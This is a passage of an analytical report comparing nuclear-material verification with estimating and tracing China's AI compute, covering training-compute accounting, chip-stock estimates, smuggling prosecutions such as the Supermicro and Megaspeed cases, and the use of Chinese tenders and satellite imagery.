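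Reinforcement learning makes training compute less clear. The model writes many attempts at a problem, and the developer trains it to favor the ones that score well. Writing takes about two operations per parameter per token, and training takes about six. If a model the size of V3 wrote 10 trillion tokens and its developer trained it on a tenth of them, this would add nearly 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or 29 percent of V3's original training compute, and nothing in the published model would reveal it.

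DeepSeek reported using about 147,000 chip-hours of further training to turn V3 into R1, some 5 percent of V3's total. But xAI said in July 2025 that it had done reinforcement learning for Grok 4 on the scale of the original training. An agreement would have to state whether the compute used to generate practice answers during reinforcement learning counts toward a threshold. Outsiders would struggle to measure it either way, because generating practice answers uses chips in much the same way as serving customers.

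Inference also uses far more chip time than training. Corvino's figures for China imply about 2.1 billion H100e-hours of inference a year and 298 million of training. DeepSeek's reported training run for V3 would be about 1 percent of the training hours and 0.1 percent of the total. Estimates of national compute use are unlikely to be precise enough to reveal a run of that size.

### Counting China's chips twice

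In 2026 ChinaTalk published two estimates of all the compute available to China. Zakaria, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, added up the supply:

| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100e) | 90 percent range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
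| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Legal purchases are the most certain figure because the sellers are public companies that publish accounts. Remote use is the least certain of the large items and makes up more than a third of the total, so the estimate depends heavily on whether "China's compute" includes chips used remotely. A treaty that counted chips by location would assign China about 1.8 million H100e and assign the rest to places such as Malaysia.

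The low and high ends of the total range are the sums of the low and high ends of the four smaller ranges. Unless the four errors tend to go the same way, the figures are unlikely to all be near their minimum or maximum at once, so a true 90 percent range would be narrower. Albright and Brannan added up their ranges for separated plutonium in the same way, and the top of their total range was, by coincidence, also about 2.7 times the bottom.

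Corvino started from demand, estimating that serving all of China's chatbots, business software, recommendation systems and surveillance takes 237,000 H100e running continuously. He assumed that chips in service are busy 55 percent of the time, which raised the requirement to 431,000 H100e. Adding 128,000 for training brought the minimum to about 558,000. He then assumed that only 20 percent of China's whole fleet is in use at any moment, which gave a total of 2.8 million.

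The two men compared results only after finishing, but their close match is weaker evidence than it seems because the 20 percent is a rough judgment based partly on conversations. At 10 percent the answer would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent 1.9 million. Corvino also seems to count some idle time twice, since his 558,000 already includes chips waiting for customers and training chips between runs. If 20 percent is the share of chips actually working, the figure to divide is about 271,000, and the total falls to 1.4 million. The two studies support an answer in the low millions but can't confirm 2.8 million.

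A reader commenting on Zakaria's article cited a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit operations, which is close to Zakaria's 1.8 million inside China, but only 0.8 million if it refers to 8-bit operations. Until someone establishes which operations it counts, the figure can't be used to settle the question, as the Pentagon's 5,113 could.

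### What a factor of two means

A twofold error in a plutonium estimate matters a great deal when a country has a small arsenal. If North Korea had 20 kg of separated plutonium, it could make four or five bombs, and with 40 kg it could make eight to ten. If it had only four, it might be unwilling to use one in a test. For Russia, with about 88 tons available for weapons, even a large error would make little practical difference.

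Pilz and colleagues found that the compute used in the largest AI training runs was growing by a factor of four to five each year, or doubling every five to six months. At that rate, an analyst who underestimates a rival's run by half is about half a year behind. Better methods can also make up for missing compute. But the half-year figure assumes that growth continues. If an agreement froze training compute, a country with twice the permitted amount would keep its advantage until someone noticed.

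Fissile material also lasts far longer than chips stay useful. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, and uranium-235 has one of 700 million years. The United States stopped making plutonium for weapons in 1988. Its total stock fell by only 4.1 tons between 1996 and 2009, mainly because of the cleanup of a former weapons plant, according to World Nuclear News' *US details plutonium stocks*. An accurate inventory from 1996 would therefore still have been nearly accurate in 2009.

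Chip inventories go out of date much faster than fissile material inventories. Zakaria estimates that China bought almost 198,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips between 2020 and 2022, but those chips now make up only about 2 percent of the country's compute. Epoch AI expects Huawei alone to produce compute equivalent to about 880,000 Nvidia H100s in 2026, nearly as much as Zakaria counted from all Chinese chipmakers to date. Zakaria's total doesn't subtract chips that have burned out.

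### Measuring what happened years ago

Inspectors could estimate all the plutonium a graphite reactor had ever made, even without its operating records, by measuring the ratio of boron-10 to boron-11 at many points in the graphite. The neutrons that produce plutonium also strike traces of boron in the graphite and destroy boron-10 much faster than boron-11. In Kang's simulation of the Yongbyon reactor, the ratio near the center fell from about 1:4, its natural level, to about 1:300.

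Kang's estimate from 200 simulated samples was 42.84 kg of plutonium, within 1.1 percent of the 42.39 kg in the simulation. Samples from the real North Korean reactor would be messier, but American researchers have tested the method successfully on the old reactors at Hanford. The method would show how much plutonium North Korea had made in its reactor, but not where that plutonium was now.

Nobody has an equivalent method for AI chips. Inspectors can count a finished model's parameters, but they can't tell from the model how many tokens it was trained on or how many failed training runs came before it. If they arrived a year later, they would need the data center's logs, which the owner could have deleted or altered.

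## Tracing smuggled AI chips, compared with illicit nuclear procurement

The estimate for smuggled chips had the widest range in Zakaria's count of China's AI compute, with a high end seven times the low end. Satellites can't identify smuggled chips, so researchers trace who ordered them, where the seller shipped them and who offered them for sale afterward. Nuclear analysts have long traced purchases this way, because countries that want centrifuges usually have to buy some of the parts abroad.

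Diversion means moving controlled goods from their declared destination or use to a forbidden one. In a typical scheme, a front company hides the real buyer, orders the goods and names a false end user with a lawful purpose. The goods travel to a transit country, where they attract less attention than a direct shipment would, and someone there sends them on. A broker finds the sellers, arranges payment and keeps the buyer and sellers apart.

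| Part of the scheme | Centrifuge parts for Libya | AI servers for China, according to American prosecutors |
|---|---|---|
| Front company | Trading firms in Dubai | A company in Southeast Asia |
| False end user | The oil and gas industry | The same company, which was supposedly storing the servers |
| Transit country | The United Arab Emirates | An unnamed country in Southeast Asia |
| Broker | B. S. A. Tahir | Ting-Wei Sun and others |

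### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch company that helped develop centrifuges for the European enrichment firm Urenco. He took designs and the names of suppliers back to Pakistan and used them to build its enrichment program. From the late 1980s, he and his associates sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

Libya wanted 10,000 centrifuges with about 100 parts each, so Khan's network had to supply roughly a million parts. Tahir, Khan's broker in Dubai, arranged for a Malaysian engineering company to machine some of the parts, and the company said it thought they were for the oil and gas industry. In October 2003, American and British intelligence followed a shipment of centrifuge parts from Dubai on the German-owned ship *BBC China*, and officials removed the parts in Italy. Libya gave up its weapons program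 that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television two months later.

Part of this had been public for decades. German television reported on Khan's purchases for Pakistan in 1979, and a Dutch court convicted him in 1983, though an appeals court threw out the verdict because he had never properly received the summons. But those reports did not cover his sales, which were uncovered by intelligence services that had informants inside the network.

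### What civil-society researchers added

Albright's institute did much to explain the network after its exposure, using court files, IAEA reports and interviews. In 2008 Albright became the first to reveal publicly that computers belonging to some of the network's Swiss members had held designs for a compact warhead. Investigators had found the files years earlier.

The institute can more credibly claim a 2013 discovery as its own. That year it published an Iranian company's inquiry about buying 100,000 ring-shaped magnets from China. Iran's basic centrifuge uses two such magnets, so the order would have been enough for 50,000 machines. Critics replied that similar magnets are used in loudspeakers. No outsider established whether the sale went through.

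Project Alpha, which King's College London started in 2011 with British government support, taught manufacturers to recognize suspicious orders. Its researchers also studied Li Fangwei, a Chinese trader better known as Karl Lee who supplied Iran's missile program. The United States had already sanctioned him, and New York prosecutors had indicted him in 2009. The researchers' 2014 study added detail about his companies and how he kept trading under sanctions.

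C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit, came closer to uncovering a case before the authorities did. In September 2016 it used Chinese corporate and trade records to describe the Hongxiang group, whose companies had done more than $500 million of trade with North Korea in about five years. Some of the goods had possible nuclear and missile uses. A week later American prosecutors unsealed charges against one of the companies and its owner. But a judge had signed the criminal complaint on August 3, so the prosecutors already had a case before C4ADS described the group.

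In 2017 C4ADS identified about 5,200 Chinese companies that had traded with North Korea over four years, and found that a small number of them handled a large share of the business. Mapping a whole trade in this way may be the most useful precedent for AI, because a government building one criminal case at a time has little reason to publish such a map.

### Finding the chip sellers

The United States banned sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Reporters easily found the resulting gray market, since selling the chips is legal inside China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) compiles their evidence. In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. A month later, the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops. One vendor told its reporter that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips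 at a time, and another described an order of 2,000.

Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Several sellers may advertise the same chips, and some may advertise chips they don't have. Sellers also told reporters how they avoided detection, for instance by labeling shipments as tea or toys.

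By November 2026 the American government had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). The largest case to produce charges involves servers from Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips.

### Supermicro: charges and one guilty plea

In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. Supermicro is not a defendant. Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer'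 pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026), and his trial will start in March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026).

Sun's guilty plea does not establish whether the other two men are guilty or how many servers reached China. Prosecutors allege that most of the servers went there, but the indictment specifically traces only $510 million worth to China, in April and May 2025.

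They allege that the Southeast Asian buyer had nowhere to put so many servers. Outsiders could sometimes spot such a mismatch. Epoch AI puts the alleged total at about 80,000 chips. At 2.1 kW each, including their share of server and network equipment, the chips would need nearly 170 MW of IT power. An analyst who had the company's purchase records and could find only a few small data centers would have good reason to ask questions, but the records were not public.

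The indictment alleges that Sun helped set out dummy servers before a Commerce Department officer came to inspect the stored ones. Patel describes surveillance footage that allegedly shows Sun and another man using a hair dryer to peel off serial-number stickers and then putting them on the dummies. Inspectors checking a chip register would therefore have to make the servers run a program, because a count of boxes and labels is too easy to fake.

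### Megaspeed: an investigation without charges

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes, but when Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites it found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. IAEA inspectors make a similar comparison when they check a plant's receipts against its stock and shipments. The missing 50,000 chips might have been in storage or in transit, and Epoch AI says anywhere from none to all of them could have reached China.

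According to the joint statement, the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, so the government was ahead of the press here too. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, the same month American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation but had announced no charges by late November 2026.

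On November 23 the United States put Megaspeed and six related firms on a trade blacklist (Liang, 2026, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*). The Commerce Department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not allege that any had taken place, a distinction that *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) draws from the text of the rule.

Singapore's police found too little evidence that Huang had committed offenses related to suspected false declarations, but they warned her for giving inaccurate information that played down her role. Inquiries into Megaspeed and six other people continue, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The company says its business is lawful. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that two Chinese firms had installed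 Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data center linked to her. This is evidence that restricted chips are in China, but it doesn't establish that they came from Megaspeed.

### Gaps in trade data

Malaysia's trade ministry is working with customs to find out whether Megaspeed's local unit, Speedmatrix, re-exported any of its chips (AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026)). Outsiders can look for discrepancies in published trade statistics. The exporting and importing countries normally each record a shipment, so a large difference between their figures may mean that goods went somewhere else.

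Suppose an exporting country recorded $3.8 billion of computer shipments to Malaysia in one year, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of computer imports from that country. If the $3.2 billion difference were all AI servers, it would represent about 100,000 chips, at the roughly $31,000 per chip in Epoch AI's Supermicro figures.

Such a gap can have innocent explanations, though. Goods that only pass through a free-trade zone may count as exports to Malaysia but not as Malaysian imports. Customs offices may classify the same server differently, and the categories usually also include ordinary computers. A gap gives investigators a reason to request shipping papers, but analysts shouldn't count all of it as smuggling.

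### How Epoch AI reached 660,000

In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought AI chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI compute. Every smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so the researchers counted at both points.

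The diversion count includes every publicly alleged case from 2024 and 2025, for a total of about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for almost 90 percent of the H100e total, so the count depends heavily on one prosecution and one investigation that has produced no charges.

The researchers then reduced the total for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, and increased it for smuggling that nobody has detected. A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose three-quarters of the alleged Supermicro chips and half the missing Megaspeed chips reached China, the middle of the ranges Epoch AI used. Adding the smaller cases and applying its typical 20 percent discount for inaccurate reporting leaves about 153,000 H100e. The detection rate does the rest:

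| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.5 million |
| 25 percent | 610,000 |
| 60 percent | 255,000 |
| 80 percent | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The main text gives the detection rate as 10 to 80 percent, but a note puts the upper end at 60. The median detection rate, about 25 percent, comes partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI argues that detection should be higher than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments. This is reasonable, but nobody has measured the rate for chips. Enforcement was also limited. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made $140 million from three reported cases, while the responsible bureau's annual budget for enforcing export controls was $55 million.

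The resale count multiplies the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 vendors, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The geometric means of these ranges are 75 vendors and about 1,560 chips each, which gives 118,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumed that about 82 percent of smuggled chips go through such vendors, and dividing by that share gives a total of 144,000. Its full resale model estimates 700,000 H100 equivalents for both years together, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

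Epoch AI averaged the two simulations, giving more weight to the diversion simulation. The combined range is narrower than either separate range, which is justified only if the errors in the two counts are largely independent. They may not be, because the same chips can appear in both counts and both draw on press reports. The bottom of the combined range, 290,000, therefore looks more certain than it should.

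### Three estimates with shared inputs

Epoch AI compared its results with the two main earlier estimates:

| Period | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 chips (CNAS) | 169,000 chips |
| 2025 | 216,000 chips (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 chips |
| Both years | 378,000 chips, or 452,000 H100e | 466,000 chips, or 663,000 H100e |

The central figures are fairly close, which isn't surprising given how wide the ranges are. CNAS's range for 2024 was 17,000 to 772,000 chips. Epoch AI's total is 23 percent higher than the earlier one in chips and 47 percent higher in H100 equivalents, because Epoch AI assumed that smugglers had moved more of the newer models.

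The estimates also share inputs. Zakaria started his ChinaTalk estimate from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its 2024 vendor numbers and most of its assumptions about sales per vendor from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged the size of the market, all three estimates are off in the same direction. Epoch AI's diversion count is the most independent part because it starts from particular cases.

### Chips are harder to recognize and easier to trace to their maker

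A single order can make a nuclear analyst suspicious, because few buyers need special steel tubes of the exact diameter a nuclear program requires. But an order for AI servers looks the same whether the buyer wants to train a forbidden model or run a chatbot, and Nvidia sells such servers in huge numbers. An analyst tracing chips therefore has to work out whether the buyer is genuine.

Stopping some of the traffic also helps less with chips than with centrifuges. A centrifuge plant needs every type of part, so seizing one crucial component can hold up thousands of machines. If customs officers seize a tenth of a smuggler's chips, the other nine-tenths still work.

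On the other hand, Khan could get parts made in an ordinary machine shop in Malaysia, but nobody can make an H100 that way. Nvidia designed most of the chips in question, a single Taiwanese company made nearly all of them, and a modest number of firms build them into servers. If these firms recorded every serial number and sale, a government could trace a chip found in China back to its first buyer. Outsiders can't do this because the records belong to the companies.

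### Rented computing that crosses no border

A Chinese company can also use advanced chips without importing any. It can rent time on servers in a country such as Malaysia, send its data over the internet and get back a trained model. The chips never leave the declared building, so there is no diversion to trace. Zakaria estimated that China was using about a million H100e this way, more than twice his figure for smuggled chips. Epoch AI left rented computing out of its estimate because American rules generally allowed it.

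Since November 19, 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required exporters to get a license to supply a data center they know will provide a "significant volume" of computing to companies based in China. Data centers already doing so must get a license within 90 days to continue. The rule exempts computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops. It also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Data centers serving Chinese companies must identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

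Commercial pressure has followed. Malaysiakini reported in *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) that DayOne, a data center operator, is moving to end its contract with Speedmatrix, which leased 18 MW from it. The 18 MW figure came from anonymous sources, and satellite images could not have shown which tenant had leased that capacity. For rented computing, the customer list matters more than the location of the chips, and outsiders rarely have that list.

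### Would the methods work under an agreement?

The United States imposed its chip export controls without China's agreement, which is why Chinese traders can advertise banned chips and talk to reporters. If China signed an agreement to register its chips, it would presumably outlaw unregistered sales. The advertisements would then disappear, along with much of the evidence for Epoch AI's resale count. Smuggling might fall as well, but outsiders could easily think it had fallen when traders were only hiding it better.

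Checking purchases against stocks would work better than it does now because both governments would have to declare their chips and chipmakers could report every sale to a common register. CNAS has proposed that American exporters notify the government of each export, re-export and change of ownership. With the declarations and sales records, verifiers could repeat the Megaspeed calculation for every large owner. If the register were public, outsiders could compare its entries with the power of each data center and report any owner with far more chips than its buildings could run.

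Customs records cover only goods that cross a border. Zakaria estimated twice as many chips from Chinese companies as smuggled chips, and most sales to American data centers leave no customs trail that Chinese officials could check. China would want someone to track those chips too. Nearly all published work on diversion looks for chips going into China, so it offers Beijing very little.

Prosecutors need to show that a particular person broke the law, but under an agreement the other side would also want to know whether the government had ordered the diversion, tolerated it or missed it. Pakistan's government said that Khan had acted without its approval. Many outside experts never believed it, and shipping papers could not settle the question.

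How fast and precise tracing must be depends on the rule it is used to enforce. The alleged Supermicro scheme began around October 2023, and prosecutors brought charges almost two and a half years later. One broker in the press reports handled an order of 2,400 H100s. Running at half their peak speed, those chips could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about five days. Tracing would almost never catch a run that short in time. It would be more useful for enforcing a cap on a country's total stock of chips, because most diverted chips would still be working when investigators identified the seller.

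## Chinese procurement records and Chinese-language sources

Customs data rarely show who uses a chip once it is inside China. To find out, researchers read Chinese tenders, company records and news reports, mostly written for Chinese readers. Nuclear analysts have used the same method for years, including in the search that found China's silo fields.

### From a television clip to 320 silos

In January 2019 *Global Times*, a Chinese state-run newspaper, reported that a unit with DF-26 missiles had held an exercise in the northwest. The military channel CCTV-7 had shown the unit's launchers driving along highways and desert roads. Kristensen used the scenery to place the launchers on a highway near Jilantai, in the north-central region of Inner Mongolia. He scanned the surrounding desert with several image services and found more than 100 launch pads, a support base, a landing strip and at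 least eight camps along a 90-kilometer corridor. He described the search in the Federation of American Scientists' *Chinese DF-26 Missile Launchers Deploy To New Missile Training Area* (2019).

Later images showed a new type of silo at Jilantai. By February 2021 Kristensen had reported 16 of them, according to RUSI's *De-constructing Talk on Missile Silo Construction in China* (2021). Workers covered the first silos with solid sheds before switching to the inflatable domes. Some silo parts lay outside the shelters, so analysts learned what a covered silo site looked like.

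That June, Decker Eveleth, a former fellow at Lewis's center, recognized the same domes at 120 sites spread over about 1,800 square kilometers near the city of Yumen. He would have needed more than 20 high-resolution images to see the whole field once, so he used near-daily images with a resolution of 3 meters, which were good enough to show the domes. Lewis and Eveleth (2021), in *Chinese ICBM Silos*, also corrected their first account, in which they had said construction began after February 2021. Older images showed work from March 2020.

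Korda and Kristensen announced about 110 more silos near Hami on July 26. A third field, in Inner Mongolia, became public on August 12. *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021) credits its discovery to a research institute of the US Air Force, so civil society found two of the three fields. The first counts totaled roughly 260 silos, and the total later rose to 320.

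### The wind turbine theory

Some people thought the domes covered wind turbine foundations. An anonymous forum member, Godzilla, made the most detailed case for this in *China Ballistic Missiles and Nuclear Arms Thread*, using Chinese project listings. The listings seemed to include two 200 MW wind farms in the Yumen area, where the sites formed one cluster of 50 and another of about 70. A rule of thumb puts turbines about 15 rotor diameters apart, or roughly 2.5 kilometers for 165-meter rotors, close to the 3 kilometers between the domes.

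This was a sensible use of public records, but the conclusion was wrong. The listings showed that companies planned wind farms nearby, but didn't show that these construction sites were part of them. Companies did build turbines in the area. Lewis noticed them too, and Futurism's *What's the carbon footprint of mutually assured destruction?* reports that he thought they powered the silos.

Better images settled whether the sites were for missile silos or wind turbines. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction*, from late 2021, showed that turbine sites that looked similar in coarse images had much smaller structures and no domes. By then builders had removed more than 40 shelters, and what appeared to be silo hatches were visible underneath. One image from Jilantai seemed to show a crew loading a missile. A later opinion piece, Pearls and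 Irritations' *The mirage of China's offensive nuclear strategy*, still favored the turbine theory, which is very hard to reconcile with the hatches.

The Pentagon at first declined to comment on the Yumen images. On August 12, Admiral Charles Richard, who led US Strategic Command, called China's expansion a "strategic breakout". China's foreign ministry said only that it was not aware of the situation at Hami.

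Whether the silos hold missiles is less certain. In December 2025 the Pentagon reported that China had probably loaded more than 100 of them. Korda (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* that the federation has not found enough evidence in satellite images to corroborate this, and that the Pentagon may be relying on spies or intercepted signals.

### What each kind of record can show

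| Record | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tender | What an organization wants, sometimes down to the chip model | The purchase may never happen |
| Award notice | Who won the contract, and often the price | Delivery and use remain unknown |
| Construction or environmental filing | Planned location, size, power and water supply | Owners change or abandon plans |
| Company registry | Owners, managers, founding date, registered capital | Front companies and layers of ownership |
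| Local government announcement | Investors, dates and milestones | Officials like to announce early |
| Technical paper or patent | Methods, equipment and collaborators | It appears late and doesn't prove use |
| Job advertisement | Skills, location and sometimes hardware | The employer may never fill the post |
| State media | Pictures of equipment, places and people | Old footage and propaganda |

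*Tracking the DF Express* (Ji 2025), a guide for nuclear analysts, recommends combining broadcast footage with the military's procurement website, company registries and patents. Broadcasters often reuse old footage, so the date of a program may not be the date of the event. The guide also advises against reading too much into deleted posts. In 2019 the Chinese army's official account on Weibo, a social media platform, deleted a post that contained no secret. The post quoted a patriotic poem, and readers had pointed out that the poet was Wang Jingwei, whom the government considers a traitor for collaborating with Japan.

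### Thousands of military tenders

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, has collected many Chinese military tenders. Its latest full study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers selected the documents with keywords and a language model, translated them with the model, and then read a large subset themselves, referring to the Chinese originals. Their definition of "AI-related" includes smart factories and virtual reality, so the 9,000 figure is not a count of AI weapons.

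The PLA wanted software to help commanders make decisions, detect American ships and submarines, and create and recognize deepfakes. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. Most budgets were small, and deadlines were often three to six months, which suggests the projects were experimental. Probasco and her colleagues could not tell whether any request led to a working system that the PLA adopted.

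The evidence from the tenders is also harder for others to check than the silo finds, which anyone could verify by buying a satellite image of the same desert. The tenders are no longer online, and the study doesn't cite them individually because they are sensitive, so readers with questions have to contact the researchers.

An earlier CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), used award notices, which are one step closer to delivery. It found 1,560 organizations that had won at least one of 2,857 AI-related contracts, and used business registries and company websites to look up the 338 that had won two or more. Nearly three-quarters of the 338 were companies that reported no state ownership, although 11 of the 15 biggest winners were state-owned firms or research institutions with defense ties. Companies reported their own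 ownership, so the study would have missed any that concealed a link to the state.

The 2,090 contracts with a published price totaled $535.5 million. The average was about $256,000, far too little to pay for training a leading model. Published awards rose 20 percent, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, though the study reports 16 percent. The increase could reflect more publishing as well as more buying.

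Such tenders would be little help in enforcing a limit on training compute. They are more relevant to promises about military AI, such as the one Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit. A request for a weapon that selects and attacks targets without human approval would at least be evidence of intent.

### Tracing Nvidia chips through tenders

Some tenders name the chips the buyer wants. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, cite a PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025 to do electromagnetic and infrared modeling with DeepSeek and Alibaba models. Sixteen H100s is also the most that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would allow outside monitored facilities. Another unit sought to rent restricted hardware rather than buy it, requesting 10 million core-hours of supercomputer time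 from a supplier able to provide Nvidia's V100 or A100 chips. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, but many other tenders required Chinese technology. They say the documents can't show how widely the PLA uses American chips.

Journalists have combined tenders with other records. For a *New York Times* investigation, C4ADS found that buyers named in procurement documents included entities already on the American trade blacklist, along with large state-affiliated universities and laboratories. Trade records pointed to a possible supply route through a Vietnamese company, which appeared to be importing servers from Taiwan labeled as containing restricted Nvidia chips and had sent similar hardware to Beijing. This is stronger evidence than a tender alone, although the hardware sent to Beijing may not have been the servers imported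 from Taiwan.

Tenders are much better for identifying buyers than for counting chips. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each, in contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026, while Epoch AI estimates that hundreds of thousands of chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. The numbers differ partly because buyers often bury the chips in large orders for many products. Costello's *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (2026), written for WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, reviewed more than 3,800 military and government records. It found that American chips were frequently disguised inside "domestic" servers, which a search for Nvidia's name could miss.

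Other researchers have had trouble repeating some of this work. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported dozens of PLA procurement documents that called for tools built on DeepSeek's models. Reuters reviewed tenders and patents and found PLA affiliates seeking and using Huawei chips, but it could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen (Taipei Times, 2025).

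### Data centers planned for the Xinjiang desert

Drawing on investment approvals, tenders and company filings, Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in data centers in the country's western deserts. Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* summarizes Bloomberg's main finding that in the last quarter of 2024, local governments in Xinjiang and Qinghai approved 39 data centers that were to use the chips. Bloomberg also confirmed that a data center was under construction outside Yiwu, a county in Xinjiang.

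If the chips were all H100s, the sites would average about 3,000 H100e each. That is well below the 10,000 H100e at which Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can detect most data centers in satellite images. Paper records may therefore reveal plans for sites that an image search would miss. The average is somewhat misleading, though, because the companies planned to put most of the capacity in one state-backed compound, which would be easier to see.

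The headline "China Secures" overstates the evidence. An approval shows that someone told a local government they would use Nvidia chips, not that they had any. RCR Wireless News' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that American officials doubted China could obtain that many chips, and that Nvidia said smuggled products were a poor basis for a data center. Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying so, but the officials' doubts deserve some weight.

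Chinese companies' announcements and accounts can also overstate how much computing capacity exists. ChinAI's *China's Compute Year in Review* translates reporting from the technology outlet Leiphone on companies that announced computing projects to raise their share price and never meant to build them. Some cloud providers took on 20 percent of a shared project but booked all of its revenue. If five companies did this with the same project, an analyst who added up their accounts would count it five times.

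### How one notice moved a date

Local announcements are most useful when analysts can compare them with images. Epoch AI's June 7, 2026 image of Building 2 at Huawei's Horinger campus showed the structure complete but construction equipment still around it. By August 18 there was little activity. That evidence alone, with the three months Epoch AI usually allows for installing servers, was consistent with an opening any time from September to November.

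Epoch AI expects the building to open on December 22 instead, because the local government's notice dated the completion paperwork to around September 23. The true date would be earlier if Huawei began installing servers while the paperwork was in progress, and only a new image could show which date is right.

Plans are much less reliable than completion notices. One report suggested the Horinger campus could grow to 50 buildings in a second phase, more than ten times the number of AI buildings complete by August 2026.

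### Adding up official capacity

Many Chinese announcements give a data center's capacity in FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second, without specifying the numerical precision. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) used Chinese-language sources to identify 207 Chinese AI data centers, whose reported capacity totals more than 750 exaFLOPS, or 750 billion billion operations per second. The government's 2025 target for AI computing was 105 exaFLOPS.

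The 750 exaFLOPS total and the official target measure different things. Only 106 of the 207 data centers were operating, and they accounted for about 350 exaFLOPS. Even that overstates working capacity, because Strider counted phased projects at their full planned size. The total also mixes 16-bit and 32-bit operations. The 350 exaFLOPS equal about 354,000 H100s if they are all 16-bit, or about 708,000 by Strider's rule of thumb if they are all 32-bit. Strider and SCSP, a technology policy group, acknowledge both problems, but their summary still compares the total with the official target.

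Local officials also have reasons to exaggerate, since a large announced project attracts investors and favorable attention from Beijing. An analyst should record announced, approved, built and operating capacity separately, and note the number format for each.

### Translation and disappearing records

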